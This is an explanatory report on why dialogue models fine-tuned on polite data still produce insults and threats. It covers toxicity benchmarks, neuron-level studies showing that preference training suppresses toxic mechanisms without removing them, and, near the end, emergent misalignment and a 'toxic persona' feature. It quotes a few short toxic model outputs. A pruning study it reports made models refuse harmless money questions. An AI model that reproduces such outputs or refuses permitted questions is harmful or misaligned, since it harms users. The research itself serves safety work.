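# Harmful outputs that fine-tuned dialogue models inherit from pretraining

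## How a dialogue model is made from a pretrained text generator

A dialogue model is a computer program that takes the conversation so far (the context) and produces the next reply. Developers once trained such systems from scratch on labelled examples of the task. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the field's shift to training one general model on a very large body of text and then adapting it. The first step, pretraining, produces a pretrained model that can continue almost any text. The second step, fine-tuning, trains that model further on a smaller dataset. For a chatbot, this is often a curated dialogue dataset, a collection of conversations that people wrote or selected to be polite and on topic.

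A model fine-tuned on courteous conversations can still produce insults, even when a search of those conversations finds no offensive language. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes a recent case involving GPT-4o-mini, an instruction-tuned model, which OpenAI had already trained to follow requests and avoid harmful replies. After further fine-tuning on Dolly, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers, the model produced the sentence "I'm going to kill you if you vote in the election", along with a sexual insult. Tests before this fine-tuning had found no such outputs.

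Researchers who build on pretrained models have warned for years that these models can produce harmful text learned in pretraining, usually in their papers' ethics statements. Li, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation with a Unified Knowledge Representation*, presented PLUG, a dialogue model built on Google's pretrained model T5. They removed profane conversations from their Reddit training data, but cautioned that T5 itself "may have seen inappropriate content in its pre-training tasks", which their filter could not remove. Roemmele, Shaffer and colleagues (2023), in *ABLIT*, fine-tuned text generators to abridge classic English novels. They noticed no harmful text in the outputs they sampled, but still judged that controlled training data "reduces this risk, but does not eliminate it". *Post-hoc Utterance Refining Method by Entity Mining for Faithful Knowledge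 Grounded Conversations* (2024) describes a plan to block listed words at output, because the model may have learned harmful utterances in pretraining.

None of the three teams tested these cautions. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, stated the claim in a testable form. They argued that cleaning only the fine-tuning data comes too late, because pretraining has already exposed the model to abusive wording, which it can "remember and use". By 2026 the idea had become background knowledge, and *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) opens its review of earlier work by stating that pretrained models inherit toxic and biased behaviour from web-scale data.

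### Predicting the next token

A text generator works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes those numbers through a stack of layers. Each layer transforms them using its weights, which are numbers set during training. The model then gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, an estimate of how likely that token is to come next. After "Thanks, that was very", a well-trained model gives "kind" a high probability and "Tuesday" almost none.

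Training adjusts the weights so that these probabilities match what people actually wrote. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, give the standard quantity that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the context, *y* is the reply a person gave, *y<sub>t</sub>* is its token at position *t*, and *θ* is the set of weights. A true next token adds about 0.7 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it one in a hundred. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the sum. The formula doesn't account for decency, so when a person on the web answered a question with a slur, training treats the slur as the correct answer and makes it more probable in similar contexts.

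Basic fine-tuning uses the same formula as pretraining, but it starts from the pretrained weights, uses different examples, and makes smaller adjustments. Roller and colleagues set the maximum learning rate, which scales each adjustment, at 0.0002 when pretraining their 2.7-billion-weight model. In fine-tuning, they used maximum rates between 0.000001 and 0.00001, which are 20 to 200 times lower.

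The model still outputs only probabilities for the next token, and a decoding procedure turns them into a reply. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Beam search extends several candidate replies in parallel and returns the one with the best overall score. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, often from a shortlist of the most likely ones. With sampling, the same weights can produce a pleasant reply on one run and an unpleasant one on the next, so a fair comparison of two models has to use the same decoding method for both.

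### How much text each stage uses

Roller and colleagues at Facebook AI Research published the size of every dataset they used to train the first BlenderBot, so that model shows the proportions well.

| Dataset | Stage | Content | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | Pretraining | Public discussion threads, up to July 2019 | 1.5 billion comments |
| ConvAI2 | Fine-tuning | Strangers getting to know each other, each playing a short persona | 140,000 utterances |
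| Empathetic Dialogues | Fine-tuning | One speaker describes a personal situation, the other listens | 50,000 utterances |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Fine-tuning | Informed discussion of a chosen topic | 194,000 utterances |
| Blended Skill Talk | Fine-tuning | Conversations mixing the skills of the other three | 76,000 utterances |

The four curated sets total 460,000 utterances, so the model trained on more than 3,000 Reddit comments for every line that a crowdworker wrote. The crowdworkers had explicit instructions to avoid toxic and biased language. The Reddit comments were filtered, but none of the nine rules screened for abuse. The rules covered known bots, non-English forums, deleted posts, links, odd characters, and comments that were too long, too short or too deep in a thread.

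Both stages have grown since. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the open model SmolLM3 went through 8 trillion tokens of pretraining and 37.5 billion tokens of later training, while Olmo 3 had 5.93 trillion and 45 billion. The ratio is now roughly 200 to 1 for SmolLM3 and 130 to 1 for Olmo 3, and the later stage includes reinforcement learning as well as example replies. Some fine-tuning sets contain millions of examples. *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) describes adapting the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 with about 2.15 million. A team that adapts a model to its own purposes with a few thousand conversations still has an imbalance between pretraining and fine-tuning data much like BlenderBot's, or a greater one.

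### Which replies are at issue

The most obvious harmful replies are insults and slurs, followed by stereotypes. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Safety of Conversational Models*, give the example of a user who mentions flying over Cape Verde and a bot that bets the people there are lazy. Other replies are harmful only in context, such as "I think so" in answer to a racist generalisation. *DialoGPT* (2019), the paper on an early Microsoft dialogue model, warned of a tendency to agree with biased or unethical statements, despite the team's efforts to remove overtly offensive training data. Sun and colleagues also count coldness or carelessness towards someone in distress as harmful. In their example, a user asks whether suicide is the only way out, and the bot calls it a good option.

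In *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021), Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues describe three kinds of safety failure in dialogue systems. A system may produce harmful content itself, as Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016, go along with harmful content from the user, or give unsafe advice in an emergency. The researchers argue that better data and modelling choices could fix the first, but that avoiding the other two requires the system to recognise what kind of situation it is in. A dataset of polite conversations may include no abusive users or people in crisis, and so no examples of how to answer them.

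Galetzka, Beyer and Schlangen (2023), in *Neural Conversation Models and How to Rein Them in*, propose as a general standard that a reply is acceptable if neither the other speaker nor any third person who knows the context could find it offensive. This test is demanding, and perhaps impossible to meet on contested topics, but it rightly includes context in the definition.

### Where a bad reply can come from

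A fine-tuned model's offensive reply can come from the pretrained weights, and this report calls such a reply an inherited output. Using that label requires ruling out two other explanations.

The fine-tuning set may have flaws that its makers overlooked. Roller and colleagues ran a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages as safe or unsafe, on human replies from ConvAI2, a dataset of polite conversations. The classifier flagged 3.8% of the replies. Some of those are surely false alarms, but finding no offensive words in a dataset still doesn't show that nothing in it is offensive.

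The model may also be copying from the context. Roller and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both observed that their models tend to repeat text from the context, so a user who types abuse may get abuse back. This tendency is still strong in newer models. In *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) had seven models continue the openings of toxic and non-toxic passages. For the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity probability was 98.75% after toxic openings and 20.33% after non-toxic ones; for the instruction-tuned version, it was 62.79% and 2.58%. (The paper describes this figure as an average score, but it is higher than the maximum score reported for the same model, so it is more plausibly the share of openings that drew a toxic continuation.) The test used passages of text, not conversations. Copying is also somewhat hard to categorise,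 because the words come from the user but the model probably learned to repeat them in pretraining.

To separate the explanations, an experimenter has to change one ingredient and keep the others fixed. Replacing the user's hostile message with a neutral one tests whether the model is copying the user. If the bad reply disappears, the context was at least a trigger. Removing suspect examples from the fine-tuning set and retraining tests whether those examples contributed. To test the role of the pretrained weights, the experimenter can give the pretrained and fine-tuned models the same contexts and compare their replies. *LaMDA* (2022), the paper on a Google dialogue model, prints such pairs side by side, but only as selected examples. Roller and colleagues ran the comparison on a larger scale and found that fine-tuning reduced unsafe replies but did not eliminate them.

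Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, repeating each combination with three random seeds. They scored the resulting models on 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer when only the wording of the question changes. Grouping the results by pretrained model gave a silhouette score (a measure of how cleanly groups separate, with a maximum of 1) of 0.104, compared with 0.028 for grouping by fine-tuning data. Both scores are low, but only the grouping by pretrained model separated the results better than chance.

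Itzhak and colleagues used LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. This could understate the effect of fine-tuning, but they found the same pattern in Llama 2 and Mistral models that other people had fine-tuned in full. A larger limitation is that their result concerns framing effects rather than insults, so it supports the idea of inheritance in general more than any claim about abuse.

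In *TuCo*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025) measure how much fine-tuning contributes to a single reply. They run the pretrained and fine-tuned versions of each layer on the same internal numbers, then count the pretrained layer's output as the pretraining part and the difference between the two outputs as the fine-tuning part. After adding up each part across the layers, they divide the size of the fine-tuning total by the combined size of both totals. A low value means that fine-tuning contributed little to the reply. This is a reason to look for the source of harmful content in pretraining, but it does not establish that the content came from there.

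All of these checks on inheritance need the original pretrained model, which is why the GPT-4o-mini case is hard to settle. The comparison there was with a chat model that OpenAI had already safety-trained. That model made no threats before fine-tuning, which could mean that the pretrained model had no tendency to make them, or that safety training had been suppressing it.

### Counting harmful replies

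All of these comparisons depend on how bad replies are identified. The simplest method is a word list, a fixed list of offensive or sensitive terms. It misses hostile sentences made of ordinary words and flags innocent uses of listed words. Roller and colleagues' figures for human replies show how much the choice of method matters. On Reddit, the word list flagged 12.9% of replies and the safety classifier flagged 18.5%, which is fairly close. On ConvAI2, the word list flagged 0.32% and the classifier 3.8%, about twelve times as many. The relative gap is larger on polite data, where a team is likely to search for bad words and conclude that there is no problem.

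A safety classifier can recognise an insult that contains no word on a blocklist, but its training data limits what it can detect. Xu and colleagues' standard examples came from about 150,000 Wikipedia comments and 8,000 offensive messages written for dialogue research, all single messages with no surrounding conversation. Sun and colleagues assembled 11,000 pairs of context and reply in which every reply looks harmless on its own, and existing tools were bad at identifying the unsafe ones. One of these tools was Perspective API, the Google service that Zhang and colleagues used to score toxicity, which is how rude, hateful or abusive a text is. Zhang and colleagues note evidence that its scores are biased across languages and contexts.

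Human judges can read the whole exchange, but they are slow and expensive, and they tend to disagree. Dinan and colleagues point out that ideas of safe language vary between cultures and individuals and change over time. Sun and colleagues settled disagreements by taking the majority view of three crowdworkers. Xu and colleagues asked each judge to estimate how much of the population would find a reply unsafe (almost nobody, under 10%, under half, or over half) and had three more people check the label.

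The judges talked to the bots themselves, with instructions to provoke them. This adversarial test produced 5,784 conversations in which about 40% of all utterances were offensive, and a third of those came from the bots. Such a test is good at finding weaknesses, but it gives a poor estimate of how often a bot would insult an ordinary user who is not trying to provoke it.

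## How harmful language enters the weights and stays there

If inherited outputs come from the pretrained weights, a pretrained model should produce harmful text before fine-tuning, even with no abuse in the context to copy. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) tested this on popular text generators of the time. Its dataset of 100,000 sentence openings became a standard test, and most later studies of toxicity inside the network use it.

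### Toxic continuations of harmless openings

The sentences came from OpenWebText, a public collection of about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Gehman and colleagues scored them with Perspective API, which estimates the probability that a reader would find a text toxic. Toxic sentences are rare on the web, so the researchers took 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale. They cut every sentence in half and kept the first half, about 12 tokens on average, as the opening. Each model wrote 25 continuations of each opening, of up to 20 tokens each.

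About 22,000 of the openings scored 0.5 or more themselves and counted as toxic, which left about 77,000 non-toxic ones. The researchers reported two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among an opening's 25 continuations, averaged over the openings. Toxicity probability is the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Pretraining text | Expected maximum toxicity (toxic / non-toxic openings) | Toxicity probability (toxic / non-toxic openings) |
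|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | Books | 0.78 / 0.58 | 90% / 60% |
| GPT-2 | Web pages linked from Reddit | 0.75 / 0.51 | 88% / 48% |
| GPT-3 | Web pages, books, Wikipedia | 0.75 / 0.52 | 87% / 50% |
| CTRL, web setting | Mixed, labelled by source | 0.73 / 0.52 | 85% / 50% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia setting | Same model | 0.71 / 0.49 | 82% / 44% |

GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the non-toxic openings in one test. GPT-3 did no better, although it has more than a thousand times as many weights as the version of GPT-2 tested.

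The 48% is the share of non-toxic openings for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, so it doesn't mean that half of what GPT-2 writes is toxic. If every non-toxic opening carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would produce that figure. Openings differ in risk, so the true average must be higher than 2.6%.

The non-toxic openings were also not typical web text. Of the 100,000 complete sentences, 50,000 scored as toxic, but only 22,000 of the openings did. At least 28,000 of the 77,000 non-toxic openings must therefore come from sentences that a person had finished offensively. In total, 1,225 openings drew a continuation scoring 0.9 from every model in the table. The innocent-looking ones among these often stopped where an insult could easily follow, at an opening quotation mark or after words such as "full of".

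A second experiment avoided this problem because it used no openings. Each model wrote 10,000 short texts, given only the marker that begins a text. Gehman and colleagues repeatedly drew random batches of these texts and recorded the worst score in each batch. In batches of 100, the worst score averaged above 0.5 for every model and 0.65 for GPT-2. In batches of 1,000, it averaged above 0.9 for most models. The models therefore produced toxic text even with no context to imitate. For GPT-2, this was less common than with openings, with 33% of batches of 25 containing a toxic text.

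CTRL's toxicity depended on whether it was given a sentence to continue. Its developers had labelled the training text by source, so that a token at the start selects a style. With the Wikipedia token and no other prompt, CTRL produced clearly less toxic text than the other models. When it was given real sentence openings, it lost most of that advantage and produced toxic text for 44% of the non-toxic ones. The weights were the same in both settings. The Wikipedia token made one part of the training data more influential, but it did not remove what the model had learned from the rest, and a few words of context were enough to bring that out.

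In *GLaM*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on a Google model with 1.2 trillion weights. They took 10,000 of the openings and generated 25 continuations of up to 100 tokens for each. The toxicity of the continuations rose closely with that of the opening. In the original sentences, more toxic openings had slightly less toxic endings, because people had usually put the offensive part in one half or the other. The model therefore followed its context more closely than the human writers had. Even after openings with low toxicity, at least one of the 25 continuations was very likely to be toxic. Du and colleagues point out that for many applications even one toxic suggestion in a hundred would be a serious problem.

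### Toxic text in the training data

Gehman and colleagues also looked for the source of this behaviour in the training data. They scored GPT-2's unreleased pretraining corpus, WebText, and its public imitation, OpenWebText. Perspective rated 4.3% of WebText's approximately eight million documents as toxic, or roughly 340,000, compared with 2.1% of OpenWebText's. WebText had twice the toxicity rate of the imitation even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit communities.

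GPT-2 trained on at least 40,000 pages that users had shared on r/The_Donald, which Reddit had put under restricted access, and at least 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. These figures are minimums because WebText has no record of where its links came from, so the researchers could trace only the documents that also appear in OpenWebText, about 29% of the total. Among the traceable pages from news sites with a reliability rating, at least 12% came from sites of low or mixed reliability. In OpenWebText, such sites had a higher proportion of toxic pages than more reliable sites did.

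Differences in toxicity between models fit the view that models learn it from their pretraining data. GPT-1 was the most toxic of the models compared, and its training corpus of books also had high toxicity. GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on similar web text, had similar toxicity scores. But these models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only weak evidence that the training data caused the differences.

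An experiment that changed only the data provides better evidence. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on toxic web documents, and the share of non-toxic openings with a toxic continuation rose from 48% to 77%. Further training on non-toxic documents lowered the share but, like the other remedies they compared, did not bring it to zero. The researchers suggest that the model may have memorised toxic examples, or that such examples affect it more strongly than ordinary text and are harder to unlearn. They measured only the model's outputs, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

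### A changing measure

All of these figures depend on Perspective, which Google has retrained since 2020. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored the same openings in February 2023. The number rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Of the 25,000 complete sentences that had scored 0.75 or more, only about 5,000 remained in that range. The text had not changed, so the whole difference came from the classifier.

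This makes it unsafe to compare a score from 2020 with one from 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues found that many researchers had done so by copying older models' results from earlier papers. Researchers also commonly score new continuations with the current classifier but keep the 2020 labels for the openings, which makes a model seem less toxic than consistent scoring would. Comparisons within a single study, where one version of the classifier scored everything, are more trustworthy.

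In 2020, Gehman and colleagues checked the classifier against their own judgments and found 88% agreement on web documents but only 80% on GPT-2's output. They warn that such tools tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions minority identities or uses African American English.

According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026, after which nobody will be able to score new outputs with it. Several recent studies have already used Detoxify, an open classifier whose scores are on a different scale.

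### Value vectors

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied how the weights of GPT-2 medium, a 24-layer model, produce toxic words. For each token, the model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer adds to these numbers in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward step processes each token's list separately.

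Lee and colleagues, following earlier work by Geva and colleagues, write the output of a feed-forward layer as a sum:

$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{h}) = \sum_{i} m_i \mathbf{v}_i, \qquad m_i = g(\mathbf{k}_i \cdot \mathbf{h})$$

Here **h** is the residual stream as it enters the layer. Each key vector **k**<sub>i</sub> and each value vector **v**<sub>i</sub> is a list of weights that stay fixed after training. The product **k**<sub>i</sub> · **h** is large when the residual stream points in the same direction as the key. The function *g* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns most negative numbers into negative values near zero. The result, *m<sub>i</sub>*, is the activation, which sets how much of value vector *i* the layer adds to the residual stream.

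A key and its value vector form one neuron. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 98,304 in total. When the input matches a key, the layer adds the corresponding value vector. The input affects the neuron's contribution only through this match.

At the end of the network, the model compares the residual stream with a vector **e**<sub>w</sub> for every word *w* in its vocabulary, and a closer match gives the word a higher probability. (Strictly, these are tokens, but most of the ones that matter here are whole words.) The effect of adding one value vector is therefore:

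$$p(w \mid \mathbf{h} + m_i\mathbf{v}_i) \;\propto\; \exp(\mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{h}) \cdot \exp(m_i\, \mathbf{e}_w \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

The second factor is the neuron's contribution. Suppose that **e**<sub>w</sub> · **v**<sub>i</sub> is 0.35 for some insult. With an activation of 2, the factor is exp(0.7), or about 2, so the neuron doubles the insult's weight relative to a word that it does not affect. With an activation of zero, the factor is 1 and the neuron has no effect. The formula is an approximation for all but the last layer because it leaves out how later layers process the addition. It can also be used to interpret a neuron, by taking the dot product of the neuron's value vector with every word's vector and finding the words that score highest.

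Lee and colleagues used a probe to choose which of the 98,304 neurons to examine. A probe is a simple classifier that takes in a network's internal numbers. They trained theirs on most of a set of 561,808 online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. Its input for each comment was the numbers from GPT-2's last layer, averaged over the comment. It correctly classified 94% of comments outside the training data. The probe is itself a list of 1,024 numbers, so it defines a direction in the same space as the value vectors. They could then look for the value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites.

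They kept the 128 closest matches, many of which promote recognisable kinds of abuse. A value vector in layer 19 promotes common swear words along with "garbage" and "trash". One in layer 12 promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promotes "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward". The network seems to store several kinds of contemptuous language, some of which don't involve swearing.

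A probe can pick up information that a model never uses, so Lee and colleagues also tested whether the probe's direction affects the output. They ran GPT-2 on the 1,199 openings from RealToxicityPrompts that most reliably produce extreme toxicity, and subtracted a multiple of that direction from the residual stream at the last layer. The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting just the swearing vector from layer 19 lowered it to 0.305. With that vector subtracted, GPT-2 continued the opening "Holy" with "Cow!" instead of a swear word.

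Subtracting the probe direction made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, with perplexity rising from 21.7 to 23.56. The experiment shows that this direction strongly influences whether GPT-2 writes toxic text, but it doesn't show that the 128 vectors are what normally pushes the residual stream that way, because the researchers subtracted the direction at the end of the network, where the contributions of all the neurons have already been added together.

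### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then asked what happens to these vectors when a developer trains the model to avoid toxic text. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method of preference training. Each training example has a context *x*, a preferred continuation *y*<sub>+</sub> and a rejected continuation *y*<sub>−</sub>. Training lowers this quantity, averaged over all examples:

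$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right)$$

The model being trained assigns a continuation the probability *π<sub>θ</sub>*, and a frozen copy of the original model assigns it the probability *π*<sub>ref</sub>. Each fraction therefore measures how much more or less likely the continuation has become since training began. The function *σ* maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the constant *β* sets how strongly a given change affects the loss.

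At the start both fractions are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. Suppose the preferred continuation becomes twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely. With *β* at 0.1, the number inside the brackets rises to about 0.14 and the loss falls to about 0.63. The formula contains only the probabilities of whole continuations, so any change to the weights that shifts them in this direction lowers the loss, whether or not it removes the mechanism that produces toxic words.

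The researchers made 24,576 pairs of continuations from Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected one was steered towards toxicity. The results stopped improving after about 6,000 pairs. The toxicity score fell to 0.208, slightly lower than with the probe subtraction, and perplexity was about the same, at 23.34.

Lee and colleagues compared every set of weights before and after DPO and found that they had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity above 0.99 throughout. The toxic value vectors still promoted the same words, but their activations had dropped. Each activation depends on the product of a key vector and the residual stream that reaches it. Since the keys had barely changed, the drop had to come from a change in the residual stream.

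Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which moved it away from the toxic keys. Most neurons are nearly inactive for any given input, and the function *g* gives them slightly negative activations. DPO had nudged thousands of their value vectors very slightly in the direction opposite to the shift, and the negative activations reversed these nudges so that they contributed to it. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypasses what the model learned in pretraining and does not remove it, and the suppression proved reversible.

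The comparison with the frozen copy discourages large departures from the model's original behaviour, and they suspect this is why the changes are so small and so widely spread. They did not test this by training without the comparison.

### How much depends on the toxic neurons

The claim that toxic vectors survive preference training has held up better than the claim that DPO works by keeping them inactive. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) tested the second claim on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Andrew Lee, first author of the original study, also co-wrote this one.

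To test whether DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, researchers took the pretrained model and set its 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO, leaving all the others unchanged. If DPO worked this way, this intervention should have reproduced most of DPO's effect.

| Model | Pretrained | After DPO | 256 toxic neurons transplanted | All four neuron groups transplanted |
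|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The table gives average toxicity scores from Detoxify, so GPT-2's figures are not comparable with those of Lee and colleagues. The transplant accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 16.5% in Mistral, about 3% in Llama, and 2.5% in Gemma. The original explanation is therefore incomplete even for GPT-2, the model it was based on, and explains very little of the effect in two of the larger models.

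Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to small shifts across the whole network. How much a neuron adds to the toxic direction depends on its activation and on which way its value vector points. The contribution falls if the neuron points towards toxicity and its activation falls, or if it points away and its activation rises. Either kind may have had a positive or a negative activation before DPO, which gives four groups. Together, these groups contained 52% to 58% of neurons in each model. The remaining neurons shifted towards toxicity, but by less in total.

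The last column of the table shows that transplanting all four groups matched or exceeded DPO in GPT-2 and Mistral, and came close in the other two models. This is less impressive than it may seem, because the groups contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity fell and none whose contribution rose. The more informative result is how little the 256 most toxic neurons contributed to the reduction in toxicity.

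Duan, Yin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion without DPO in *GloSS over Toxicity*. In GPT-2 medium, multiplying the activations of toxic vectors by ten made the output much more toxic, but suppressing them lowered the toxicity score by less than 0.08. The remaining neurons could still push the residual stream in the same direction. When the researchers flipped the signs of activations so that all the neurons pushed towards toxicity, the score was close to 1, and when all pushed away, it fell towards 0.

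Duan and colleagues also found that the layers share this direction. The five most toxic directions they extracted came from layers 14 to 21 and were nearly identical. Adding the one from layer 14 to an average, harmless residual stream in layer 1 or layer 24 changed the stream's top words from ordinary words to swear words. On this view, toxicity is a direction to which many neurons contribute a little, and the vectors that Lee and colleagues found are the ones most closely aligned with it. A single direction may be too simple a description, however. Yang and colleagues described toxicity in GPT-2 with three directions and found that one neuron could raise toxicity along one of them while lowering it along another.

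More recent measurements help to reconcile these results. Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, compared DPO with their own method on two sizes of GPT-2 and on Gemma 2B. Activations changed most in the neurons most aligned with the toxic direction and those most opposed to it, and changed little in neutral neurons. Lee and colleagues were therefore right that DPO strongly affects the toxic neurons, but there are so few of them that smaller changes elsewhere can easily add up to a larger total. On a sample toxic sentence, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also found that DPO's changes were weak and spread over many layers and tokens, including non-toxic tokens.

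Researchers can also check what remains by converting the residual stream into word probabilities at every layer, as if the network ended there. Lee and colleagues did this for openings that made GPT-2 write a particular swear word, and found that the layers promoted that word far less after DPO. *IF-GUIDE* (2025), which presents another way of reducing toxicity, applied the same technique to the open model Pythia-1B with 426 openings. Both the original and the DPO version began to promote toxic words at around layer 10, after which the probability of those words rose sharply. DPO evidently reduced this promotion less in Pythia than in GPT-2, so findings from one small model may not generalise.

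### Evidence from larger models

The models in these studies have at most eight billion weights, and the researchers applied DPO to them directly after pretraining. Commercial chat models go through much longer training. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) covers instruction-tuned models with up to 32 billion weights, but it examines compliance with harmful requests, including requests for hate speech, which is different from insulting a user unprompted.

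For each weight, researchers estimated how much harder it would be for the model to produce a set of harmful answers if that weight were zero. They set aside the weights that mattered for ordinary tasks and zeroed those of the rest that mattered most for the harmful answers. Zeroing between 0.0005% and 0.001% of all weights (40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even when the model could not fall back on refusing. Doing the same to random weights of similar size had no such effect. Zeroing weights identified from malware requests alone also reduced hate speech, so different kinds of harm seem to depend on some of the same weights.

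The pruned models could still recognise harmful requests and explain what was wrong with them, so pruning had not removed their knowledge of the subject. They also became overcautious, for example by refusing harmless questions about money more often. Orgad and colleagues say that the weights they removed are necessary for harmful answers but do not produce them alone.

This concentration was much weaker in models that had only been pretrained, where reducing harmful answers also damaged general ability. The researchers tracked it through saved versions of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3. After pretraining, and after training on example answers, pruning worked mostly by making the model refuse. It impaired the harmful answers themselves only from the DPO stage onwards. Preference training on this scale seems to reorganise the mechanism that produces harmful answers, a larger change than the slight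 offset Lee and colleagues saw after about 6,000 pairs, but it does not erase that mechanism. The finding also suggests that harmful and ordinary language are more tightly entangled in a purely pretrained model, the starting point for many dialogue systems.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) links such internal structures in GPT-4o to particular kinds of pretraining text. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad example makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects too. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal numbers down into thousands of features, few of which are active at once. They trained it on the numbers that the pretrained version of GPT-4o produced while processing its pretraining data.

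When the researchers artificially activated features in GPT-4o, one feature pushed the model towards this bad behaviour more than any other. They named it the "toxic persona" feature because, in the pretraining data, it responded most strongly to "quotes from morally questionable characters". It was present before any chat training, so it is a good candidate for something that a fine-tuned model inherits. However, the texts that activate a feature most strongly did not necessarily create it, so this does not prove that such quotes taught GPT-4o to be toxic.

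Most experiments on emergent misalignment use synthetic examples, which leaves the role of naturally occurring text unclear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) traces which documents in a pretraining corpus activate the relevant persona features, and tests whether training on those documents can itself cause the misalignment.

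## Why a small dataset changes only part of the model's behaviour

Preference training leaves the vectors that promote toxic words in GPT-2 almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on polite conversations also leaves much of the pretrained model in place, partly because of the loss function it minimises.

### What the fine-tuning loss contains

Take a curated dialogue dataset of *N* pairs, each with a context *x<sup>i</sup>* and a reply *y<sup>i</sup>*. Basic fine-tuning lowers this quantity:

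$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y^i \mid x^i)$$

The fine-tuning loss uses the same formula as pretraining, but it is computed only on the contexts in the fine-tuning dataset. If nobody in those conversations insults the other speaker, the loss does not measure how the model replies to insults. A model that answers insults with slurs can then have the same loss as one that answers them calmly.

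The loss has no term for hostile replies to friendly messages. Those replies become rarer only because the probabilities of all possible replies to a context add up to 1, so making the polite reply more likely makes the others less likely overall.

Fine-tuning still affects contexts outside the dataset, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Suppose that training takes one small step of size *η* on the pair (*x*, *y*). For some other context *x′* and reply *y′*, the change is approximately:

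$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \;\approx\; \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y' \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each ∇ term lists how much a small increase in each weight changes the log-probability of the reply. The product is large and positive if the same weights strongly affect both replies in the same direction. It is near zero if the replies depend on different weights, and negative if changes to shared weights make one reply more likely and the other less likely.

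At the start of fine-tuning, both lists come from the pretrained weights. The dataset determines which replies training makes more likely, and the starting weights determine how far that effect spreads to other contexts. The approximation holds only for a small step, because the lists change as training continues.

### Training with a penalty on departure

Some training methods include the pretrained model in the formula itself. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, analyse the version common in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward *r* scores each reply, and training maximises the average reward minus a penalty:

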